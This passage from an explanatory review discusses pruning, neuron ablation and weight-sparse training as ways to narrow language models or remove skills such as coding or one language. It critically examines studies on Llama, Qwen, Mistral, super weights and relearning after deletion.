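Both kinds of pruning gave a better trade-off between size and data than distillation or training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only aggressive pruning consistently reached 97% accuracy. Group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Pruning quickly, letting the accuracy drop, and then repairing the network often worked best.

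The count of examples excludes those used to train the broad network, so the advantage applies only to someone who already has one. Distillation also needs the broad network, but its student starts with random weights, while a pruned network starts with trained ones. Pruning could do better for that reason alone, even if no neurons are specific to even digits. The researchers didn't test the small networks on odd digits, so we don't know how narrow they became.

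### Narrowing Llama to Python

Michaud and colleagues then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about one billion weights, into a model that only predicts Python code. They deleted the MLP neurons and residual stream coordinates with the lowest attribution scores on Python files. The loss rose quickly even when they removed few neurons, but moderate recovery training on Python brought it back down.

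Training with group lasso beforehand made the model easier to prune but slightly increased its loss. Overall, pruning the ordinary model and repairing it was a more efficient way to reach a given loss on Python. That comparison doesn't cover the main benefit of group lasso in the parity experiment, which was that it removed the other skill. The researchers didn't check whether it had a similar effect in Llama.

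The researchers pruned between 50% and 95% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and between 50% and 90% of the residual stream's coordinates. For comparison, they trained models of nine sizes from scratch and distilled models of the same nine sizes from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For a given size and amount of Python data, pruning followed by recovery reached a much lower loss than training from scratch or distillation. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't adjust the training settings for each model size. As in the digit experiment, the distilled models started from random weights, so the comparison doesn't show how well distillation would work on a student that was already trained.

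### Random cuts

If pruning helped because it selected the right neurons for Python, a random selection should do worse. Michaud and colleagues found that it did, but only at first. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the stream's coordinates. The model with the targeted cut took 5,365 steps of recovery training to match the original model's loss of about 1.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of 27% for the correct next token. By then the randomly cut model had almost the same loss, 1.301.

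This is evidence against a localised set of Python neurons. Suppose a model had 100,000 neurons and used only 10,000 of them for Python. Deleting the 50,000 least relevant neurons would leave the Python neurons untouched, while a random cut of the same size would delete about 5,000 of them. The randomly cut model would have to relearn what those neurons did, so it should lag behind the other for a long time. If the relevant features are instead spread over most of the neurons, as superposition would suggest, either cut leaves a usable share of them.

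One other possible explanation is the recovery training. In the parity experiment, the researchers kept it too short for the network to learn the skill from scratch. With Llama, they continued until the loss matched the original model's, and a model that retains most of its general knowledge of text might relearn a good deal of Python in that time. The result therefore shows that the choice of neurons hardly matters when pruning is followed by this much training. It is weaker evidence about where the original model stored its knowledge of Python.

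The scoring was also simple. The logarithms of the attribution scores and the true ablation scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for coordinates of the stream, so the cut to the stream was close to random, though it was meant to be targeted. Scores from the intact model also become outdated after a cut, as in GPT-2 small. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, rescored the surviving parts of Llama models after pruning. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the old one after a 10% cut, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50% cut.

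Even a perfect score of this kind would measure how much a neuron matters for Python, not whether it matters more for Python than for other text. A neuron that helps with every kind of text would rank near the top. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small set of code-selective neurons. To look for them, one would compare each neuron's score across different kinds of text.

Michaud and colleagues tested the models only on Python, so it is also unknown what else the pruning removed. Two models with the same loss on Python could differ greatly in their other abilities. The targeted pruning may or may not have removed more knowledge of French or of viruses than the random pruning did. For an engineer who wants a safer model, what was removed matters more than a small difference in loss.

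The paper connects the result to a broader disagreement about general models. If these models' breadth comes from many task-specific circuits, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones into a small model. If it comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model may never match the general model at its one task. The results of the random cuts fit the second view, but also the first if the circuits are spread over many shared neurons.

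### How often random pruning does well

Other researchers have also found that a random choice of what to prune can be hard to beat. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, found that removing whole structures at random worked surprisingly well, especially when they removed little. In *DRPruning* (2024), pruning runs kept noticeably different parts but ended with no significant difference in perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to $e$ raised to the loss. The paper attributes this to interchangeable parameters.

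A score can do worse than chance even without recovery training. Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, removed entire layers from three small models and tested them immediately. They chose the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least on sample text, and compared the damage with the average from ten random choices. Choosing by score always did less damage than the random average in the Qwen and Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model that Michaud and colleagues narrowed to Python, it did more damage than the random average when they removed two or four of the 16 layers, and less when they removed six. *PALS* (2026) reports that using gradient-based scores to decide how many weights to remove from each layer also gave worse results than random allocation.

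These failures concern particular scores and don't show that all parts are equally useful. Pandhare and Dhoka also found that the sample text could matter a lot. When they removed six layers from the Qwen model using only English text, perplexity on three Indian languages rose by 89% on average. With an equal mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi, it rose by 31%. The benefit extended to Tamil, which wasn't in the mixture. In the Llama model, however, the same mixture made perplexity on Tamil far worse when they removed two layers.

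### Pruning with data from one domain

A number of researchers have used this dependence on sample text, known as calibration data, to derive specialised models. Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, did so for four programming languages. They used Wanda, a pruning method that scores the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $j$ to output $i$ as

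$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|,$$

where $\|X_j\|$ is the overall size of input $j$ on the calibration data. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 with an input of size 2 scores only 2. The same weight can therefore survive when the calibration data is Python and disappear when it is Java.

They removed half of CodeLlama-13B's weights, using 128 calibration examples per language and no recovery training. The table gives the percentage of programming problems the model solved when it had ten attempts at each.

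| Calibration data | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | **61.0** | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | **60.1** | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | **57.1** | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | **60.2** |

For every language, calibrating on data in that language gave the best pruned model, three to five points above the average of the other three. The benchmark has only 164 problems, so five points are about eight problems, and the researchers drew the calibration examples with one fixed seed. The consistency across languages makes chance a less likely explanation, but for JavaScript, the matching data beat the Python data by only about one problem. The pruned models are also far from narrow, since the one pruned for Python still solved 54 to 59% of the problems in the other languages.

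Puccioni and colleagues also compared which weights survived in a Gemma model. The surviving weights were more similar between two sets of mathematics data than between mathematics and translation data. They take this as evidence that different domains activate different regions of the model. But the formula would almost inevitably keep somewhat different weights for different text, because the sizes of the inputs vary with the text. A weight that survives only with mathematics data may still be useful for translation but have fallen just below the cutoff there.

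Their controls don't test the random-pruning result. They compared matching calibration data with data from other domains and with general web text, which shows that the content of the data affects the outcome, but they included no random cut and no recovery training. A random cut of half the weights would probably do very badly without recovery training, but this would not contradict Michaud and colleagues, who also found that the targeted cut was better at first. A test of their result would have to check whether that advantage lasts after recovery training.

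Some indirect evidence suggests that it may not. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux et al., 2025) compared Wanda with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights without using calibration data. After half of the weights were removed from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 59.2% with Wanda and 41.2% with magnitude pruning. Training each pruned layer to reproduce the original layer's output brought both versions to 61.5%. Wanda still had slightly better perplexity, and in a half-billion-parameter model its accuracy remained four points higher. Magnitude pruning isn't random, so this comparison doesn't directly test the random-pruning result in these models.

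Wagner and colleagues also report that using code instead of general web text as calibration data raised a coding score by 60%. Since the same data was used for both the pruning and the repair, the gain may come largely from the repair.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, prune whole neurons to produce a model for a chosen language, domain and task. For a model that answers medical questions in Chinese, they would collect varied Chinese texts, varied medical texts and varied question-answering examples. They delete a neuron only if removing it barely changes its layer's output on each of the three collections. This rule protects the wanted skill, but it also protects neurons that help with Chinese poetry or English medical texts.

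Removing a quarter of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to specialise it in Chinese medicine lowered its score on a Chinese medical exam from 50.6 to 48.7 and its average on general tests from 59.3 to 52.4. The best rival pruning method scored 26.9 on the exam. But the rivals were general-purpose methods that mostly made coarser cuts, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the domain data from that of cutting neurons one by one. Again, there was no recovery training and no comparison with removing neurons at random. In *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the usual calibration data preserves fluent text but neglects particular domains and tasks.

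Salim and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they varied the data for pruning and for recovery separately. They tried to preserve Llama models' ability to solve school mathematics problems. Mathematics problems, alone or mixed with general text, were the best data for deciding what to prune. For recovery, general instructions worked better than mathematics problems, even on mathematics tests. This suggests that domain data can improve the choice of which parts to prune, and that a short recovery doesn't erase the benefit. But they ran each configuration once, used only 1.5 million tokens from each dataset for recovery, and did not include random pruning in their main comparison.

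They also found that the ability to follow instructions disappeared before most other abilities. After a 30% cut without recovery, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge declined more slowly. Much of the apparent loss in mathematics may therefore have been a failure to answer in the required form. The same problem would affect any test of what a narrowed model has forgotten. A model that fails questions about viruses may have lost the knowledge, or only the ability to answer questions, which a little training on unrelated instructions could restore.

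## Deleting the neurons for one language or subject

Michaud and colleagues ranked Llama's neurons by their importance for Python but didn't check whether the same neurons mattered just as much for other text. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) made this kind of comparison for all 939,008 MLP neurons in three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The researchers looked for neurons that respond mainly to one of four school subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and then for neurons that respond mainly to English, Spanish, Chinese or program code.

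Let $M_{d,n}$ be the average size of neuron $n$'s output on text from domain $d$, ignoring its sign. The neuron's domain share is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}.$$

A neuron that responds equally to all four domains has a 25% share for each. Armstrong and colleagues called a neuron strongly selective if one of its shares exceeded 60%, which means its activity on that domain is more than 4.5 times its average activity on the other three. For example, a neuron with average outputs of 0.7 on code and 0.1 on each of the three human languages has a 70% share for code.

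They then zeroed the outputs of the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a domain (4,587 to 9,175 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the resulting damage and subtracted the damage done by deleting a random 2% of neurons. The table gives the ranges across the three models.

| | School subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | none | 0.65–1.14% |
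| Average damage to the same domain | 0.121–0.181 (accuracy) | 1.82–3.37 (loss) |
| Average damage to other domains | 0.031–0.076 (accuracy) | −0.060 to 0.006 (loss) |

An increase of 1.82 in the loss divides the typical probability of the correct next token by 6, and an increase of 3.37 divides it by 29. The largest effect was on Chinese in Mistral, where the deletion raised the loss by 8.58 on Chinese but by only 0.013 on English.

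The models do represent the subject of a question. A linear classifier could identify it from their activations with over 85% accuracy. This is possible even without selective neurons, because a classifier can add up many weak signals. Suppose each of 100 neurons differs between biology and history by only 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise. Their sum then differs by two standard deviations, enough to tell the two subjects apart 84% of the time. No small set of these neurons would be a good target for deletion.

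The contrast is real but less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper describes the damage from deleting a subject's neurons as flat, but on average accuracy fell more on that subject than on the others. It also says the ratio between these two drops is at most 2.4 in any model, but its ranges imply at least 3.9 in one of them. If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, the drop on the same subject was 12 to 18 percentage points, which isn't negligible.

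Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the sets of neurons for different languages barely overlap. This is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a neuron's shares add up to 100%, so it can't have a high share for two languages at once. The sets for school subjects barely overlap either, but the deletion results are much better evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Code neurons and arithmetic

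A clean result on four domains is weak evidence about abilities outside them. Armstrong and colleagues gave the damaged models 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems in English. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Deleted neurons | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | **18.7** | **5.3** | **18.0** |
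| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Deleting the code neurons lowered scores by 17.3 points more than random deletion in Qwen, 24.0 in Llama and 16.0 in Mistral. An engineer who deleted these neurons to stop a model from programming would also have removed much of its ability to do arithmetic, and the tests on English, Spanish and Chinese text did not show this loss.

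The domain share couldn't have revealed the dependency because arithmetic wasn't one of the domains, and a neuron's selectivity depends partly on which domains are compared. If the neuron with a 70% share for code were just as active on arithmetic as on code, adding arithmetic as a fifth domain would lower its share for code to 0.7/1.7, or 41%, and it would no longer count as strongly selective.

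With 150 problems, a difference of up to about ten points between two conditions could be chance. The loss from deleting code neurons is larger than that in all three models, so it is probably real, though there was only one random deletion to compare with. One possible cause is that code and arithmetic share neurons that handle numbers or carry out a procedure step by step. Another is that the deletion damaged the models' ability to write equations more than their ability to reason, since they had to write out their solutions. Multiple-choice problems that require no written solution would help to distinguish these explanations.

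The evidence from Llama is also less clear than the evidence from the other two. Llama lost 13.3 points when the researchers deleted its English neurons and 10.0 when they deleted its Chinese neurons, so its arithmetic seems to be sensitive to several kinds of damage.

### Does the training data explain the difference?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that selective neurons form only where the training data divides into groups with different tokens. Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them adjusts largely the same weights.

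The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The three models differ in family, size and architecture as well as training data, and no experiment varied the training data alone. The same problem affects the paper's claim that selective neurons matter more in larger models, which is based on one model of each size.

The paper's most specific evidence comes from deleting the Chinese neurons, which lowered Llama's arithmetic score by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3 but raised Mistral's by 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues say this order matches the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data, but they only presume what those amounts were. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it presumably saw the most Chinese mathematics and, by this reasoning, should have lost the most points. The changes for Qwen and Mistral also amount to only two problems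 and one problem, respectively. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, as researchers can do when they plan a removal before pretraining.

Other work supports the general idea better. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons whose range of outputs differs between seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese, which shares many of its characters. Replacing the outputs of 232 neurons shared by these two languages with their average on the other languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Doing the same to the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*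 (2026) likewise argues that writing systems shape these models' internal organisation more than linguistic structure does.

If shared tokens lead to shared neurons, the removal of Chinese from Mistral may have looked clean partly because Japanese wasn't among the test languages. A neuron used for both Chinese and Japanese would have looked specific to Chinese, and deleting it would probably damage Japanese too.

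### Super weights

Armstrong and colleagues never deleted the most active 0.1% of neurons in each model, because some very active neurons are necessary for everything the model does. In extreme cases, a single weight can be this important. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest of the other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

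This super weight is one of the weights through which neuron 7,003 in layer 2 writes to the residual stream. The neuron's output is already unusually large, and the weight turns it into an enormous value in one coordinate of the stream, at one position in the text. That value persists through the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far too much probability to common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the most likely word in the damaged model is "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous value without restoring the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

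A set of neurons that included neuron 7,003 would therefore seem essential to whatever domain it was meant to represent. Such a neuron is unlikely to be in a domain's set, though, since it should be about equally active on all domains and have a share near 25%. The random control is at greater risk, because a random 2% of neurons has a 2% chance of including any particular one. If it included a neuron like this, deleting the set would make the model collapse, and the comparison would be useless. This risk matters especially in a study with only one random set.

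Leaving out the most active neurons reduces this risk but may not eliminate it. Armstrong and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all positions in passages of 512 tokens. A neuron with an output of 500 at one position and zero everywhere else would average only about 1, which may not put it in the top 0.1%.

It isn't known whether every model has super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, or equivalent ones, in five models, including an earlier version of Mistral-7B. All five collapsed. When they deleted the two largest weights of the relevant kind in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, they found no effect. But Yu and colleagues identified super weights by looking for spikes in activity, and the super weight in Llama-7B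 isn't the model's largest weight. The other five models may therefore have super weights that a search by size would miss.

### Whether an active neuron is a necessary one

The domain share measures activity, and a neuron can be active without being necessary. Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters since Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They counted how often each neuron's output was above zero in each of several languages and divided these frequencies by their sum, so that they added up to 1. With $p_k$ for the result in language $k$, the score is

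$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A low score means the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. With seven languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores 1.95, while one active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those rarely active in any language.

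Setting the neurons for one language to zero raised perplexity mainly in that language. GPT-4 also graded answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Deleting the Chinese neurons lowered the grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, compared with 4.18 after random deletion. One answer about climbing Mount Everest began in traditional instead of simplified Chinese characters and then switched to English, but it still described the climb. The deletion had damaged the model's ability to write simplified Chinese more than its understanding of the question.

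Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can be active for a language without being necessary for it. They deleted LAPE neurons from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Accuracy in the target language fell by at most 0.6 points. Their method, CRANE, works backwards from the model's output, dividing the credit for it among the neurons that contributed. It then selects neurons whose credit is unusually concentrated in a few examples of one language.

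They score a deletion by the harmonic mean of two quantities. The first is the accuracy lost in the target language divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in another language. The second is the share of the target language's original accuracy that was lost. Deleting CRANE's Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3% in Vietnamese and from 45.8% to 35.2% in English. The two quantities are therefore 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58 and 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

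This is far better than the zero scored by LAPE's Vietnamese neurons, but losing over ten points in English would be a poor result for excision. CRANE's Chinese neurons did worse, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.15 for a random set of the same size. Deleting them harmed both English and Vietnamese more than Chinese. The paper's claim that CRANE consistently beats random deletion is therefore wrong for Chinese.

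The two groups measured different things. Answering a multiple-choice question requires a model to understand Chinese but not to write it, and Tang and colleagues found LAPE neurons mostly in the first and last layers, where the model converts text to and from its internal representations. This could partly explain why the deletion harmed written answers but not multiple-choice ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also had a model grade written answers, and deleting LAPE's Chinese neurons didn't lower those grades. The model they tested was much smaller, though, and its written Chinese was already poor, averaging 2.37 out of 10.

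Armstrong and colleagues showed that a method based on activity can find necessary neurons, at least for predicting text. They deleted 2% of all neurons for each language, whereas LAPE selects about 1% for all languages together. They also measured the size of the neurons' outputs instead of how often the outputs were positive. Their Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, so the deletion may have removed the ability to write these languages while leaving some understanding intact, but they didn't test this.

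LAPE can miss important neurons because it counts only positive outputs. In many current models, including Llama, the output of a neuron's activation function can also be slightly negative, which LAPE treats as inactivity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the whole range of outputs instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage, while ablating the English neurons found by the newer method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Some of the neurons found by the newer method distinguish English from other languages through their negative outputs.

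### Removing a skill and relearning it

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) made an early attempt to delete selective neurons. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activity on the unwanted kind of text by its average activity on text the model should still handle. With only two domains, this ranks neurons in the same order as the domain share. For example, a ratio of 3 corresponds to a share of 75%. They deleted 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of the model can take over a task when some neurons are removed.

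Deleting selected neurons from OPT-6.7B, an older language model from Meta, reduced its accuracy at predicting code by about 80% of its original value and its accuracy on general text by about 20%. A milder cut reduced accuracy on code by about 35% and on general text by 5%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, which is expected if languages with similar tokens share neurons.

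Skills were easier to separate in models trained with dropout than in the Pythia models, which were trained without it. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to create redundant copies of each skill. They suggest that dropout makes individual neurons more specialised, but the models also differed in other ways. They also expected deletion to remove a skill more thoroughly than methods that only suppress it, but they didn't test whether a little training would restore the skill.

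In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran that kind of test on much smaller models, including DistilBERT, a compact 66-million-parameter version of BERT that they had trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and deleted the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915.

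The neurons most responsive to place names had been in the last layer, but after retraining they were more common in an earlier one. Many had previously responded to related words. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". An engineer who deleted the original neurons and then checked only the same locations would miss the relearned concept.

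But the experiment doesn't show that the skill survived the deletion. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the same labelled examples that had originally taught it the task, and the original training had taken only three passes. They didn't compare the recovery with how fast a model without the skill would learn it. The deletion also destroyed the model's ability to find names of any kind, not just place names. In another small model, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting those for place names. The study does show that the remaining network can quickly take on a deleted function, given the data.

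### Maps that go out of date

Even training that isn't meant to restore a function can change where a model performs it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as fine-tuning proceeded. They measured how much each connection affected the output before and after, and added up the changes. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Circuits shifted even for tasks the model had already mastered. Some of this movement may come from the search method, since repeated searches in an unchanged model can also return different connections.

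They then tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning can show which parts of the model to train. They updated 800 weight matrices from the circuit and froze the rest. On arithmetic, this worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 matrices chosen at random, so the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights. Results improved when they chose the matrices from a circuit found after an ordinary round of fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the earlier circuit was out of date, but the approach requires fine-tuning the model once to find out which matrices to train.

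Since MLP blocks changed less, Chen and colleagues expected older maps to work better for removing factual knowledge, which they associate with these blocks. When they trained a model to forget hazardous biology, updating the mapped parts gave an error rate of 73.6% on questions about it, compared with 71.6% for random parts. Updating the mapped parts also preserved slightly more of the model's other knowledge. For a copying skill that depends on attention, the error rates were almost identical, at 95.5% and 95.2%. The two-point advantage on biology is in the expected direction, but it is small.

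Maps of MLP neurons can also become less accurate when a model is trained further. Le and Li found their neurons in the base version of Llama 2 and deleted the same ones from the further-trained chat version. Deleting the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese performance by 12.0 points, compared with 14.9 in the base model. Deleting the English neurons lowered English performance by only 3.1 points, compared with 11.0 in the base model. Super weights seem to be more stable, since Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in the base and instruction-tuned versions of the models they compared. An engineer who plans to fine-tune a model and delete part of it should therefore fine-tune first and then locate the neurons.

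## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

When Armstrong and colleagues deleted the neurons most selective for code, the models also lost much of their ability to do arithmetic. Ordinary training does not encourage a network to separate such functions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change this by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which they call channels. Spreading a concept over many neurons or channels uses up connections the model needs for other things, so the model should rely less on superposition.

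Weight sparsity differs from activation sparsity, in which each feature is rarely active but may connect to any number of others, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains. A weight of zero transmits no signal on any input, so it can't cause interference.

### Enforcing the zeros

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. At the start of training, any weight can be nonzero. After every update, the program keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models, which leaves about 4,000 nonzero weights in a matrix of four million. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if its next update makes it larger in absolute value than one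 of the weights kept.

The constraint also applies to the biases and to the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. One table stays dense. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow each other. Gao and colleagues also made the activations mildly sparse by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at many points in the network. The training text was Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

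### Pruning to a target loss

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable was defined earlier as a set or a string. Others involve closing nested lists or telling a "for" loop from a "while" loop.

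For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%. The circuit's nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

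The search learns a mask. Each node has a trainable number, and the node is on when the number is positive. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + c\,k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes that are on and $c$ sets the price of a node. As in DiscoGP, only the gradient calculation treats the on/off settings as continuous. The program then ranks the nodes by their numbers and finds the value of $k$ that just reaches the target loss.

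The researchers mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit, using averages over the general training text. These averages can supply much less information about the task than those García-Carrasco and colleagues used, which came from the task's template.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on one attention head, which computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token. The head attends most to tokens whose keys match the query and copies a third quantity, the value, from them. The circuit works as follows:

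1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening quote. A second responds positively to a double quote and negatively to a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value to the last token, where a positive number favours a closing double quote and a negative one favours a closing single quote.

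The researchers tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value across the general training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant approximates the query well but not perfectly.

The two neurons and two sets of attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Cutting those nine would excise the circuit more precisely than deleting all four components, which would also remove 32 connections that may serve other functions.

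### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention channel in layer 2 detects opening brackets. Its head attends about equally to all tokens, so it averages the detector's output over the text so far, and this average serves as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then makes two closing brackets more likely if the average exceeds a threshold.

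This mechanism should fail on long lists. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.08. In a nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens, the detector's average output is 0.10, and the model correctly closes two brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05, and the model closes only one.

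Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model does fail in this way, and that its errors follow the strength of the depth signal. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence of faithfulness than a sufficiency score, because they concern the unpruned model's behaviour on inputs that the pruning didn't use. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average brackets too, although they could fail for other reasons.

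The published diagram has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in later layers. The researchers removed some parts by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They acknowledge that this can hide superposition. To check one of these changes, they replaced the output of a later attention block on the depth channel with a multiple of the earlier block's output plus a constant. This raised the loss on general text by 0.0007, while setting the later output to zero raised it by 0.004. The later block therefore seems mostly to amplify the earlier block's output.

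They also examined the circuit for telling sets from strings. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set or string. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers could only partly explain this circuit. They had picked these three circuits because they looked simple, so the others are probably harder to explain.

### Smaller circuits and an expensive model

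Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on general text. Part of this difference may come from counting edges rather than nodes. If ten nodes in one layer connect to ten in the next, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with 90% of those weights at zero has ten. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the sparse circuits have one-sixteenth as many nodes.

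When the researchers ablated a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the circuit's task collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore describes the string-closing connections as both sufficient and necessary. The test did not measure the effect on other tasks, which an engineer would need to know before deleting the circuit.

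In a later experiment, the extracted circuits also weren't necessary for every task. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 small. On name completion and a task about documenting code, ablating the circuits they found had almost no effect or improved performance. But only about 68% of this model's weights were zero, it had no activation sparsity, and they ranked the nodes with gradient-based scores instead of learning a mask. The result is therefore more a warning about milder sparsity and simpler searches than a contradiction of the OpenAI result.

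Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better, because each neuron then has fewer connections and the model has more ways to arrange them.

The larger problem is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors do most of their work in units designed for solid blocks of numbers, and programs can't use these units efficiently when zeros are scattered through the weights. On one common chip, the specialized units perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose units about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros on the slower units could therefore save time only when fewer than about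 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found a benefit below 1%. Training also has to compute updates for the weights at zero, since any of them might become nonzero again.

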